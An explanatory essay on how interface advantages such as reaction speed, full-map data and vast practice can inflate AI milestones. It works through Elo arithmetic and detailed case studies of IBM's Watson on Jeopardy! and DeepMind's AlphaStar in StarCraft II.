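# Do machine advantages in staged competitions inflate AI milestones?

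## What a win shows, and what else can produce it

A machine's win over a human champion could mean that the machine decides better or that it acts faster, and the final score is the same either way.

Wins over human champions make up much of the public history of artificial intelligence (AI). IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champion team, OG, in 2019. Each was a staged competition, a contest between machine and people arranged for show or as a test, with rules chosen in advance. Each also became a milestone, a result that people take as a sign that AI has reached a stated level, such as beating the best human player.

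The value of a milestone depends on what produced the win. Skill is the quality of a player's decisions in the task, regardless of how fast the player carries them out or how the information arrives. The interface determines what the player sees and how its choices become actions. A person playing a strategy game looks at a screen and uses a mouse, while a program may receive structured input, which is game facts delivered as data (positions, health, ranges), and send its orders directly to the game's software. General capability is ability that carries over to other tasks and changed conditions.

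### Equal terms and carry-over

When a machine wins, people often confuse whether it would still win on equal terms with whether the win shows anything beyond that one task. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. Faster hands can't explain AlphaGo's 4–1 win, because a human helper entered the position and placed the stones. Yet its successors could not cope with variations of the game without further training, a point Gary Marcus made and *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) discusses. Conversely, a program could learn any new video game in an afternoon and play each like a decent amateur, but beat a professional only because it reacts in a few thousandths of a second. That program would lose on equal terms and still have a good deal of general capability.

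People probably infer general ability from a win because the inference is safe with human players. Someone who plays chess very well must have learned it, using a general ability to learn, and so could presumably have learned much else. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for a machine, because its makers can give it skill by other means. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply unlimited practice. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on file and returns the action stored there. With enough situations on file, such a table could master any video game but would be useless at everything else. OpenAI Five, though not a lookup table, trained on 45,000 years of play and could handle only a restricted version of Dota 2, with 16 of the game's more than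 100 characters.

Chollet concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. That seems right for systems built for one game. His conclusion is weaker for a system that also does well, without retraining, at many things its makers never prepared it for. But the evidence of that system's general capability comes from the other tasks, and the win adds little.

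An advantage can therefore inflate the answer to either question. Quick reactions make a machine look more likely to win on equal terms than it is. Vast practice doesn't necessarily do that, because after 45,000 years of it a machine may really choose better moves, whatever its interface. But the practice does inflate guesses about how the machine would do elsewhere, because spectators credit it with the learning ability a person would have needed to get that good.

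### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues looked at the complaints that players, journalists and researchers had made about well-known matches and sorted the causes into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What has to be equal | Example | Usually favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The information and its form | OpenAI Five read the health and attack value of every unit in sight; a person has to click on each unit | Machine |
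| Output | The available actions, their speed and precision | OpenAI Five picked an ability, a target and an offset in one command; a person needs key presses and imprecise mouse movements | Machine |
| Experience | Time spent playing | OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play | Machine |
| Knowledge | Access to facts that others compiled | Deep Blue had a database of openings and endgames; most human matches ban such aids | Machine |
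| Compute | Computational power | A chess program's search covers far more positions than a person can consider | Machine, if one counts positions; hard to say if one counts energy |
| Psychological | Swings in performance from emotion and fatigue | Kasparov spoke of fear and of the need to rest; Deep Blue had neither | Machine |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | A newcomer who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid | **People, heavily** |

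The judgment about common sense dates from 2019 and concerns programs that learned a game from scratch. A language model trained on a large body of text starts with a good deal of common-sense knowledge, so the entry may overstate the disadvantage for newer systems.

Contests between people are much less strict. Organisers regulate input and output through weight classes, leagues for disabled athletes and bans on performance-altering drugs, and tournaments have disqualified video game players for using mice with programmable macros. Advantages on the other dimensions count as part of being good at the game. People praise a grandmaster for knowing more openings, calculating further ahead or keeping calmer under pressure, but may find the same advantages unfair in a machine.

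That is partly a double standard. If skill is the quality of decisions, it includes the calculation that produced them, in Deep Blue as much as in Kasparov, so the objection that deep search made the match unequal looks weak. The objection is much stronger when the question is whether the machine's skill carries over to other tasks, because a chess search helps only with tasks that are rather like chess.

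Whether an advantage is unfair also depends on the game. Strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting, but it would be absurd to give the stronger player better pieces in chess. Peter Stone and colleagues, who proposed rules for football between robots and people, wrote of "preserving the essence of the game". Under their rules, a robot should not run much faster than a person can, and robots should signal to each other only by sounds that people could hear. This principle is fairly easy to apply to Go, since a camera and a robot arm would have made AlphaGo more impressive engineering but no better at Go. It is harder to apply to fast video games, where hand speed is part of what human players train, and most of the disputes over input and output have been about these games. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair comparison is impossible, but their list is still useful to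 someone who doubts that conclusion.

### Why the score cannot separate skill from speed

The Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives a common scale for skill and advantage. On it the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each wins. If one player leads by d points, that player's expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

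Players with equal Elo ratings are expected to score 50% each. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 64%, a lead of 200 raises it to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one.

Now let d be the sum of the machine's lead in skill and the advantage it gets from its interface, both in Elo points. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

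| Skill gap | Interface advantage | Sum (d) | Expected score | Expected score without the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +200 | 0 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 0 | +200 | 200 | 76% | 50% |
| −100 | +300 | 200 | 76% | 36% |

The machine in the bottom row is the weaker player but still wins about three games in four, so nobody could identify it from the results alone. Playing more games would not help, because a longer match gives a better estimate of the sum but leaves the split as uncertain as before. Telling the rows apart requires changing the conditions, as DeepMind did when it made AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, move a camera around the map. An experiment that removes or weakens one feature and measures the change in results is called an ablation. The right-hand column shows what an ideal ablation would find.

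An advantage changes the expected score most when the players are evenly matched. An extra 200 Elo points raises an equal player's expected score from 50% to 76%, but raises that of a player who already leads by 600 only from 97% to 99%. So when a machine is far better than any person, an advantage from its interface hardly affects who wins. Milestones, however, tend to come when a machine first overtakes the best human player. The two are then close in strength, and an advantage of 100 points can raise the machine's expected score from 43% to 57%. Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ win over Kasparov corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points, and six games is very few to estimate it from.

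The sum is a simplification. An interface advantage is unlikely to be worth the same number of points against every opponent, and a machine that trained with superhuman speed may have built its whole strategy around it. Slowing it down without retraining it would then leave it with a strategy that no longer works, so the ablation would understate its skill.

When a contest can't be rerun, statistics can sometimes partly separate a competitor's strength from its other advantages. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, and it ranks the models using a statistical model from the same family as Elo's. Its voters may be rewarding long, neatly formatted answers as well as correct ones. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added separate terms for style, so that each result depended on the models'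 strength plus an advantage from length and formatting, just as d above has two parts. They measured length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-word gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40. Length had the largest effect of the style features. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

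The regression needs variation, though. A model's answers are sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter, but a game program that sees the whole map in every match provides no such variation. Li and colleagues also warn that their data are observational, so correcting for length may remove some real quality, for example when an answer is long because it explains its reasoning. A similar problem could arise with speed in a game, where a player may respond early because it read the situation well.

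### Performance and competence

The interface term in the formula can also be negative. A machine that leads by 100 points in skill but has an interface handicap of 300 points will score about 24%, and most spectators will conclude that it plays badly.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged AI researchers to apply the distinction in both directions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate it with a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. If the aim is to measure judgement, a machine that wins on reaction time alone is somewhat like the student who cheated,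 even if it broke no rule.

Infants and animals, like a nervous student, can know more than their performance shows, and researchers have long tried to allow for this. Babies drop their toys as though they had no idea that things fall. But when experimenters showed them objects that floated without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, so poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle to performance does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language, but he never acquired its grammar. After that, the difference between chimpanzees and children looked more like a difference in their ability to learn language.

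Firestone drew three rules for "species-fair" comparison from research on image recognition:

- **Put human limits on the machine.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to work even when the classifier looked through a model of the human retina. The changes that passed this test fooled people as well, at least when they saw the picture briefly.
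- **Put machine limits on people.** Classifiers label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which seems mad until one remembers that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, and people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
- **Align the task.** Human recognition collapses suddenly when a fragment of a picture shrinks past a critical size, and machine recognition had seemed to fade gradually. The fragments in that comparison came from tests on people. When Funke and colleagues used fragments selected for the machine, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

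Developers can put human limits on a game program by adding an action delay, a pause between the program's choice and its effect that imitates human reaction time. Firestone lists a constant view of the full map, machine-level calculation speed and superhuman response times among the advantages that game programs have and people cannot, and suggests that these may explain some of the strategies that experts find nonsensical.

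In the clearest recent case of test conditions favoring people, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed, as Millière and Rathkopf report, that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no such preparation. When he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had been given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a single test result neither establishes nor disproves a capacity.

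Comparisons can also be unfair to the machine. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner calls the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic who faults a machine for an odd mistake may be comparing it with an expert at their best.

Both distortions can occur in one match, and they can offset each other. OpenAI Five had far more practice than any person, but it started without the everyday knowledge that lets a human beginner guess what an unfamiliar object is for. It presumably spent some of its 45,000 years of practice learning what people already know. If its practice were limited, for the sake of fairness, to what a professional fits into a career, it might well lose to ordinary players, and no one would learn how good its decisions can become.

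## Winning the buzzer: Watson on Jeopardy!

Jeopardy! is an American television quiz in which three contestants race to answer clues. In February 2011, it aired a match between two human champions and Watson, a computer system that IBM had spent about four years building to answer questions posed in ordinary English. Watson's opponents, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, were arguably the two best players in the show's history. Jennings had won 74 games in a row, and Rutter had won more prize money than anyone else. The show recorded the match in January at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, before an audience of IBM executives and clients.

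The two-game match ran over three evenings. The dollar scores below come from Markoff's *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (2011) and PC Tech Magazine's *Computer finishes off human opponents on 'Jeopardy!'* (2011).

| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through game 1 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| End of game 1 | 35,734 | 4,800 | 10,400 |
| Game 2 alone | 41,413 | 19,200 | 11,200 |
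| Match total | 77,147 | 24,000 | 21,600 |

The second game was closer than its score suggests, since Jennings led for a good part of it. Ferrucci (2013), who headed the IBM team, later described the worldwide news that a computer had been better than human experts at answering a broad range of questions in natural language. That description covers only answering, but Jeopardy! also rewards pressing a button at the right moment, and Watson was extremely good at that.

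### One clue, step by step

Each of the two main rounds has 30 clues, arranged in six categories of five. An ordinary clue goes like this:

1. The player in control of the board picks a category and a dollar amount. The clue appears on the board, and at the same moment Watson receives it as text.
2. The host, Alex Trebek, reads the clue aloud. The players can already be working out an answer, but they can't yet buzz in.
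3. When he finishes, a member of the show's staff turns on a light that tells the players their buzzers are live. Watson gets an electronic signal at that instant.
4. Anyone who presses too early loses the use of the buzzer for about a quarter of a second, which is usually long enough to lose the clue.
5. The first valid press wins the right to answer. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and reopens the clue to the others.

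Before the broadcast, IBM's David Gondek said in *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!* (2010) that the system produced an answer and an estimate of the probability that it was right. If the estimate was high enough, Watson sent a signal to a mechanical thumb mounted on the same type of buzzer that people use. Greg Lindsay, who played practice games against Watson, recalled in McKinsey's *Changing the game* that IBM and the show's owners had argued for months about the details of the match, including whether Watson would need a physical thumb.

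Having no camera or microphone also put Watson at a disadvantage. It couldn't hear its opponents' wrong answers, and at one point it repeated one. The producers left out clues that used sound or video, as they do for contestants who are blind or deaf.

### Reacting and anticipating

Markoff reported that Watson could press the buzzer in as little as 10 milliseconds (ms) when it was highly confident. A person who waits to see the light needs a few tenths of a second. Gondek gave no figure, but he stressed that the press was not instantaneous and that on some clues Watson would not finish its analysis in time to buzz. Jennings, writing in Slate after the match, mentioned a "microsecond-precise jolt of current", but that describes the trigger, and Watson's mechanical thumb still had to move. The 10 ms figure is therefore best read as Watson's fastest press, not its usual one.

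Watson took longer when it was less sure. "It sort of wants to get beaten when it doesn't have high confidence," Ferrucci told Markoff. This makes the effects of speed and knowledge harder to separate, because Watson was fastest on the clues it was most likely to get right.

IBM argued in its defence that the best players don't wait for the light. Gondek explained that they listen to the host and time the press for the end of his last word, so they can beat Watson's best possible reaction time. Watson could only react to the signal. Markoff wrote that Jennings and Rutter sometimes got in with virtually no lag, at the risk of pressing early. Both players said afterwards that Watson's buzzing was not necessarily unfair, though Rutter based this on having beaten it "a couple of times".

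Jennings was blunter in Slate, writing that Watson "couldn't be beaten on speed" and that even in games between people, the fastest player on the buzzer wins more often than the fastest thinker. In *Jeopardy Champion*, former champion LeeAundra Keany recalled a game in which she knew about 40% more answers than she was able to give, because one of her human opponents was better on the buzzer.

In *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, the blogger dreeves (2011) accepted that Watson had an unfair advantage in reaction time and that the champions had one in hearing the host, and thought it would be quite a coincidence if the two cancelled out. He proposed treating all presses in the first fraction of a second as simultaneous and picking the winner at random. This would have been an easy way to test Watson without its speed advantage, but nobody played the match that way.

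Watson's advantage may also have changed during a game. *Ed Toutant Report on Watson Jeopardy! Visit* pointed out that people need several clues to adjust their timing to the light, so Watson's lead on the buzzer should be largest at the start. The televised match fits this only in part. Watson answered 11 of the first 15 clues correctly, according to CIO Insight's *Watson Jeopardy Showdown Day 1* (2011), and Rutter had tied it by the end of the round. But Watson's most lopsided round was the next one, when it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues even though the champions had had a whole round to adjust.

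### What a faster thumb is worth

Suppose three players are equally knowledgeable. Each attempts 70% of the clues, independently of the others, and all three are equally accurate when they answer. This example ignores second chances after a wrong answer. The chance that nobody attempts a clue is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so somebody answers 97.3% of the clues. If the players are equally likely to win the buzzer, each answers a third of those, or about 32% of all clues.

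If one player wins every contested buzz, that player answers every clue it attempts, which is 70%. The other two can answer only when the fast player stays silent, so they divide the remaining 27.3% and get about 14% each. The fast player answers about five times as many clues as either opponent, even though all three know the same amount.

| Fast player's chance when all three buzz | Fast player's share of clues | Each opponent's share |
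|---|---|---|
| 33% (equal buzzers) | 32% | 32% |
| 70% | 55% | 21% |
| 100% | 70% | 14% |

The middle row assumes that the two opponents are equally quick, which gives the fast player about an 82% chance of winning the buzz when only one opponent competes for it. Even with this smaller advantage, each opponent gets well under half as many clues as the fast player. A viewer would probably conclude that the fast player knew far more, which is the same error as attributing an Elo gap entirely to skill when part of it comes from the interface.

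The example also shows the limit of buzzer speed, since even the fastest player can't win more clues than it attempts. Watson took 24 of the 30 clues in that round, so it must have been ready to answer about 80% of them.

### Simulating the contest

Nobody could replay the broadcast match with Watson buzzing more slowly, but IBM had a simulator of the whole game. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) describe in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* how they built it to train Watson's betting and choice of clues over millions of simulated games.

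For each ordinary clue, the simulator draws at random which players try to buzz, which of them have the right answer and, if more than one buzzes, who gets in first. It contains no language. The researchers based the simulated human players on about 3,000 past episodes. They couldn't observe buzz attempts directly, because the records don't show who pressed and lost the race. So they tried many combinations of attempt rate and accuracy and kept the one that best reproduced how often each possible outcome had occurred. The fit also showed that people tend to know, and to miss, the same clues, so the model's human players are mildly correlated with each other. The model treats Watson as independent of them.

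They made three versions of the human player, based on ordinary contestants, the 100 players who had won the most games, and the top ten.

| | Average contestant | Champion (top 100) | Grand Champion (top 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to buzz | 61% | 80% | 85.5% |
| Right after winning the buzz | 87% | 89% | 91.5% |
| Right on a Daily Double | 64% | 75% | 80.5% |
| Right in Final Jeopardy | 50% | 60% | 66% |
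| Watson's chance of winning the buzz against two such players | about 80% | 73% | 70% |

The bottom row largely settles the argument about anticipation. Better players did beat Watson to the buzzer more often, as Gondek said they could. But three equal players would each win a third of these races, and Watson won more than two-thirds, even against the strongest opponents. The figure for Grand Champions is an estimate, since nearly all of Watson's practice was against weaker players.

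The simulator predicted real games fairly well. In autumn 2010, Watson played 55 practice games against players who had reached the later stages of the show's annual Tournament of Champions, and the researchers made their predictions beforehand.

| Watson's results | Predicted | Actual (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 72.4% | 70.9% ± 6.1 |
| In the lead before Final Jeopardy | 80.6% | 89.1% ± 4.2 |
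| Too far ahead to be caught before Final Jeopardy | 50.2% | 54.5% ± 6.7 |
| Control of the board | 51.6% | 50.0% ± 0.9 |
| Average final score | $24,950 | $23,900 ± 1,900 |

This is good agreement for such a simple model, but not a very severe test. With an uncertainty of six points, a predicted win rate of 66% or 76% would also have looked fine. The agreement also doesn't confirm each of the model's inputs, because a Watson that knew slightly more but buzzed slightly slower could have produced much the same results.

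The simulator does isolate the effect of strategy. One clue in the first round and two in the second are Daily Doubles, hidden squares that only the player who finds them may answer, so there is no race to buzz. That player first bets up to their whole score or a fixed limit, whichever is higher. Watson calculated where these squares were likely to be and how much to bet, based on its chance of being right and the state of the game. In simulation, better betting on Daily Doubles raised its win rate from 61% to 67%. In two-game matches against Grand Champions, choosing clues strategically instead of in board order raised it from 62% to 71%. Watson won 50% of simulated games with simple strategy rules and 70% with all its advanced strategies.

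So about 20 percentage points came from strategy, where Watson really was better than people. On the last Daily Double of a game, human bets lowered the player's chance of winning by an estimated 3 to 4 percentage points, while Watson's lowered it by about a quarter of a point on average.

The other 50% still reflects both what Watson could answer and how fast it buzzed. Three equal players would each win a third of their games, so Watson had an edge even without clever strategy. Tesauro and colleagues could have set Watson's chance of winning a three-way buzzer race to one in three and rerun the simulator, but they report no such run. They also don't give Watson's own attempt rate or accuracy on ordinary clues.

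The published figures allow a rough estimate. In the 55 practice games, Watson controlled the board half the time, so it gave about half of the correct answers. If it was as accurate as the champions, who tried to buzz on 80% of clues, it would have needed to attempt only about 63% of clues to get that half, given its advantage on the buzzer. With equal buzzers, the same 63% would have earned it about 27% of the answers, fewer than either opponent. This estimate ignores second chances and Daily Doubles, and Watson's real accuracy could shift it in either direction. Still, it suggests that the typical champion had an answer ready more often than Watson did.

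A player who answered fewer clues than Watson could still have won, because a few large bets can outweigh many ordinary clues. Lindsay won all three of his practice games against an earlier version of Watson, mainly by hunting for Daily Doubles and betting heavily on them. Jennings tried the same in the televised match. Late in the second game, he narrowed the last Daily Double down to two squares but picked the wrong one, and Watson then found it. IBM's researchers told Markoff that the match might have come down to the last clue if Jennings had got that Daily Double.

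Another weakness of the model is that it assumes all people are equally good on the buzzer, which Jennings and Keany both deny. A champion who buzzes unusually fast wins more clues, and the fitting procedure would record this as a higher attempt rate, as if the champion knew more. Some of the 85.5% for Grand Champions may therefore reflect buzzer speed rather than knowledge.

### What the buzzer cannot explain

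A fast thumb is worth nothing to a player with bad answers. If a player is right with probability p, a clue worth $1,000 brings in on average

$1,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000 × (2p − 1)

On a $1,000 clue, winning the buzzer is worth an average of $800 to a player who is right 90% of the time, $400 at 70% accuracy, and nothing at 50%. Below 50%, the player loses money on average. Buzzing faster therefore helps only a player who is right more than half the time, and it helps more as accuracy rises. Watson usually buzzed only when it estimated its chance of being right at above roughly 50%, so it also needed that estimate to be realistic.

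Computers could not do this a few years earlier. At the end of 2008, Watson attempted about 70% of clues, got about 70% of those right, and sometimes took two hours to answer, according to TV Insider's *On 'Jeopardy!' 15 Years Ago, IBM's Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*. A buzzer advantage would not have made that system competitive. By the broadcast it answered within seconds, and it got nearly all its clues right in the round where it took 24 of 30, according to Maerz (2011) in *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2*. The clues also required more than simple look-ups. For example, Watson correctly answered "What is narcolepsy?" to a clue telling contestants that they just needed a nap and didn't have the sleep disorder that can make people nod off standing up.

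Final Jeopardy, the last clue of each game, does not use the buzzer. Players bet after seeing only the category, then have 30 seconds to write an answer. In the first game, the category was U.S. cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and its second largest after a battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by a string of question marks, and lost only the $947 it had bet. *IBM's Watson on 'Jeopardy'* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reported that all three correctly named Bram Stoker in the second game. Across both games, the two men gave four correct answers out of four, and Watson gave one out of two.

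Two clues are weak evidence, but the practice games suggest the same thing. Watson played 55 games against former champions, and the published percentages imply that 24 were still open when Final Jeopardy began. Watson led in 19 of those 24 but won only nine of the 24. In past episodes, the leader won about 65% of open games. Part of the shortfall may be due to bad luck or stronger opponents, since champions answer the last clue correctly more often than most contestants do. Final Jeopardy also requires every player to answer, so Watson could no longer stay silent when it was unsure. Still, these results give no sign that Watson was better than the champions at Final Jeopardy, where buzzer speed didn't count.

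## Action rate, precision and the camera: AlphaStar in StarCraft II

In the strategy game StarCraft II, speed matters throughout, whereas on Jeopardy! it mattered at one instant per clue. Two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and fight, all without taking turns. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Fog hides any part of the map that a player's units can't see. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which differ so much that professionals usually specialise in one.

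Fast, exact control of individual units, which players call "micro", can let a small army beat a larger one. For example, the Stalker, a basic Protoss unit, has an ability called Blink that moves it instantly over a short distance. A player can blink each Stalker out of range just before it dies, while the others all shoot at the same target. This keeps the Stalkers alive and firing while enemy units die one by one, but it takes a separate, accurate command for each damaged unit within a second or so. A person has to pick the unit out of a moving crowd with a mouse, whereas a program can specify the unit and coordinates directly.

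Micro, the control of individual units in battle, doesn't win matches on its own. Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that simple programs have long controlled dozens of units individually, yet they lose to highly skilled people. The dispute over AlphaStar is about how much of its success came from control that no person could match.

### Ten wins, one loss and the ladder

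DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in secret, in December 2018. Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, lost 5–0, but he is a Zerg specialist and had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. A week later, Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, also lost 5–0, playing his own race, Protoss. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the results, ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players. Luck is a poor explanation for AlphaStar's ten straight wins, since a player facing equals has about a one in a thousand chance of winning ten games in a row.

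DeepMind revealed the matches in a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one more game live, against a version that had to look at the map through a camera, and won. That summer AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder, the public ranking system that pairs players of similar strength. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) published the results in Nature in October, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which described a much-changed program.

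| | Ten wins, December 2018 | Live loss, January 2019 | Final ladder version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map, except where fog hid it | One screenful, through a camera | One screenful, through a camera |
| Training | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Scope | Protoss only, one map | Protoss only, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Ladder players |
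| Result | 10–0 | 0–1 | 61 wins in 90 games |

Several things changed between each version and the next, so the results alone can't tell us what any one advantage was worth.

### What the averages left out

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM). In January, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM over the matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through a higher click rate, faster reactions or direct access to the game's data. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added in a note that TLO's key settings had raised his figure, and that AlphaStar's effective APM in bursts was sometimes higher than either player's.

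Korzekwa, who works at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, examined what the actions were. These are his figures for the second game against MaNa. They come from different software than DeepMind's averages and are lower for both players.

| | AlphaStar | MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM | 180 | 270 |
| Highest APM over five seconds | 495 | 615 |
| When the peak came | In battle, near the end | Early, before any serious fighting |
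| What it consisted of | Exact combat commands | Switching between groups of units without giving orders |

MaNa averaged more actions per minute (APM) than AlphaStar, but at his peak he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, perhaps to warm up his fingers. Korzekwa used similarly pointless key presses to raise his own APM from 50 to 130 against the game's built-in opponent, and he played about as well as before.

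AlphaStar's action rate peaked during the fight that probably won it the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base in a tight group, aimed their fire at his most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked his workers. Throughout the fight, it kept up production at its own base.

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, but the limits still allowed very fast bursts. Irpan, a machine-learning blogger who used to follow professional StarCraft, gives the limits as 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The first limit allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and AlphaStar could have taken all 50 in a single second. A burst also used little of the minute's allowance, since five seconds at 500 APM takes about 42 actions out of 300. A program that does little while its economy grows can therefore have a modest average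 and still be extremely fast in every battle.

Viewers reported bursts of 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute (APM), but the way the game counts actions may account for part of that. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, the game's APM counter can register one of the program's commands as up to three actions, because a single command can select units, choose an ability and set a target.

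### Fifteen professional replays

Replays can help show whether people can match such bursts in battle, since a replay file lists every command each player gave. Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 tournament replays featuring them. He left out files that no longer opened and some that repeated a player, map or pairing of races, and he stopped at 15 replays, when he thought he had enough data. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks and watched the game to see whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He then added two to four more stretches of combat. For comparison, he took about ten peaks from each of AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

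Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, most of their peaks fell between 200 and 350. A few were much higher, but these seemed to mix fighting with repeated clicks and orders for new units. Serral, a top player of the time, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds just after two battles, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key. Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 APM on combat commands alone.

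In the five games, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and six times it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. Its top burst was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa. One human professional won with a combat peak of only 215, though Korzekwa may have missed a higher one.

He listed several possible sources of error:

- A small number of Reddit users and friends chose the fast players, so he may have missed faster ones.
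- He is not an expert on the game, and he judged by eye what counted as combat.
- His software placed events a few seconds off, which could matter a lot with five-second windows.
- The five-second window was a community habit, and another length might give different results.
- The software left out some actions, including camera movements, and he hadn't checked exactly which.

The choice of players matters most, because a single clear example of a person fighting at 500 APM would disprove the claim that nobody can. AlphaStar's bursts would still be about one and a half to two and a half times as fast as the usual human peak in combat, and APM does not measure its perfect accuracy.

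Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he is confident only that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. This weaker claim seems right. DeepMind's average action rates don't count against it, because they cover the whole game and the advantage was in the battles. But the replays can't show that a slower AlphaStar would have lost, because nobody has tested a slower version in the same match.

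Irpan defended the program on different grounds. He was impressed by its judgement in micro, which consists of many small decisions about when to attack and when to retreat. Earlier programs took thousands of actions per minute but were nowhere near professional level. One could also argue that AlphaStar's bursts are themselves a kind of skill. Professionals can press keys 600 times a minute, so if they give fewer commands in battle, the main limit may be how fast they can decide, not how fast they can move their fingers.

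This argument has some merit, but human peaks of 600 APM come largely from keys that a player can press without aiming. Picking one damaged Stalker out of a crowd takes aim as well as judgement, and AlphaStar never had to aim. The replays don't show how much of a person's delay comes from aiming and how much from judgement.

Speed and strategy were also hard to separate in these games because AlphaStar's choice of army may have depended on its speed. Immortals, a heavier Protoss unit, normally beat Stalkers, but AlphaStar kept building Stalkers. In the fourth game against MaNa, its Stalkers wore down his Immortals and destroyed them all. Irpan suspected that relying so heavily on Stalkers may work only with superhuman micro. If so, building them was a good decision for AlphaStar but would have been a bad one for MaNa, who lacked its control.

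### The whole map and the camera

In its ten wins, AlphaStar also saw more than a person could. It received a list of every visible unit on the map, with each unit's properties. A person sees one screenful in detail, plus a small overview map, and has to move the camera to look closely anywhere else. In one game, MaNa built Dark Templars, cloaked units that appear on screen only as a faint shimmer. As soon as they came within range, AlphaStar began building Observers, which reveal cloaked units. Irpan points out that AlphaStar didn't have to notice a shimmer, because it received the unit's type and position as data.

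DeepMind answered that AlphaStar switched its attention between places about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. But the switching rate doesn't measure how much the camera limits a player. A person looking at one battle can't see the details of another and has to use an action to go back, while AlphaStar could see both throughout.

AlphaStar played the live game in January without the full view, and MaNa won by repeatedly raiding its base from a flying transport. AlphaStar kept marching its whole army back and forth in response. The loss has at least three possible explanations, which Korzekwa sets out, so ten wins with the full view and one loss without it don't show how much the view mattered.

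One explanation is that AlphaStar couldn't cope with the camera. It seemed to split its army less readily than before and to be less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, which would make sense if it had to remember whatever was off screen.

This version may also have lost because it hadn't trained enough. It had trained for seven days, about half as long as the ones that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa worked out from DeepMind's charts that versions with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. A gap that large could account for the loss even if the camera made no difference.

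The remaining possibility is that AlphaStar had the same weakness all along and MaNa needed six games to find it. He had faced a different version in each game, which made AlphaStar's habits harder to learn. Korzekwa attributed the loss mostly to the camera and the short training but couldn't rule this out. It was also only one game, which AlphaStar could have lost even if it would usually beat MaNa.

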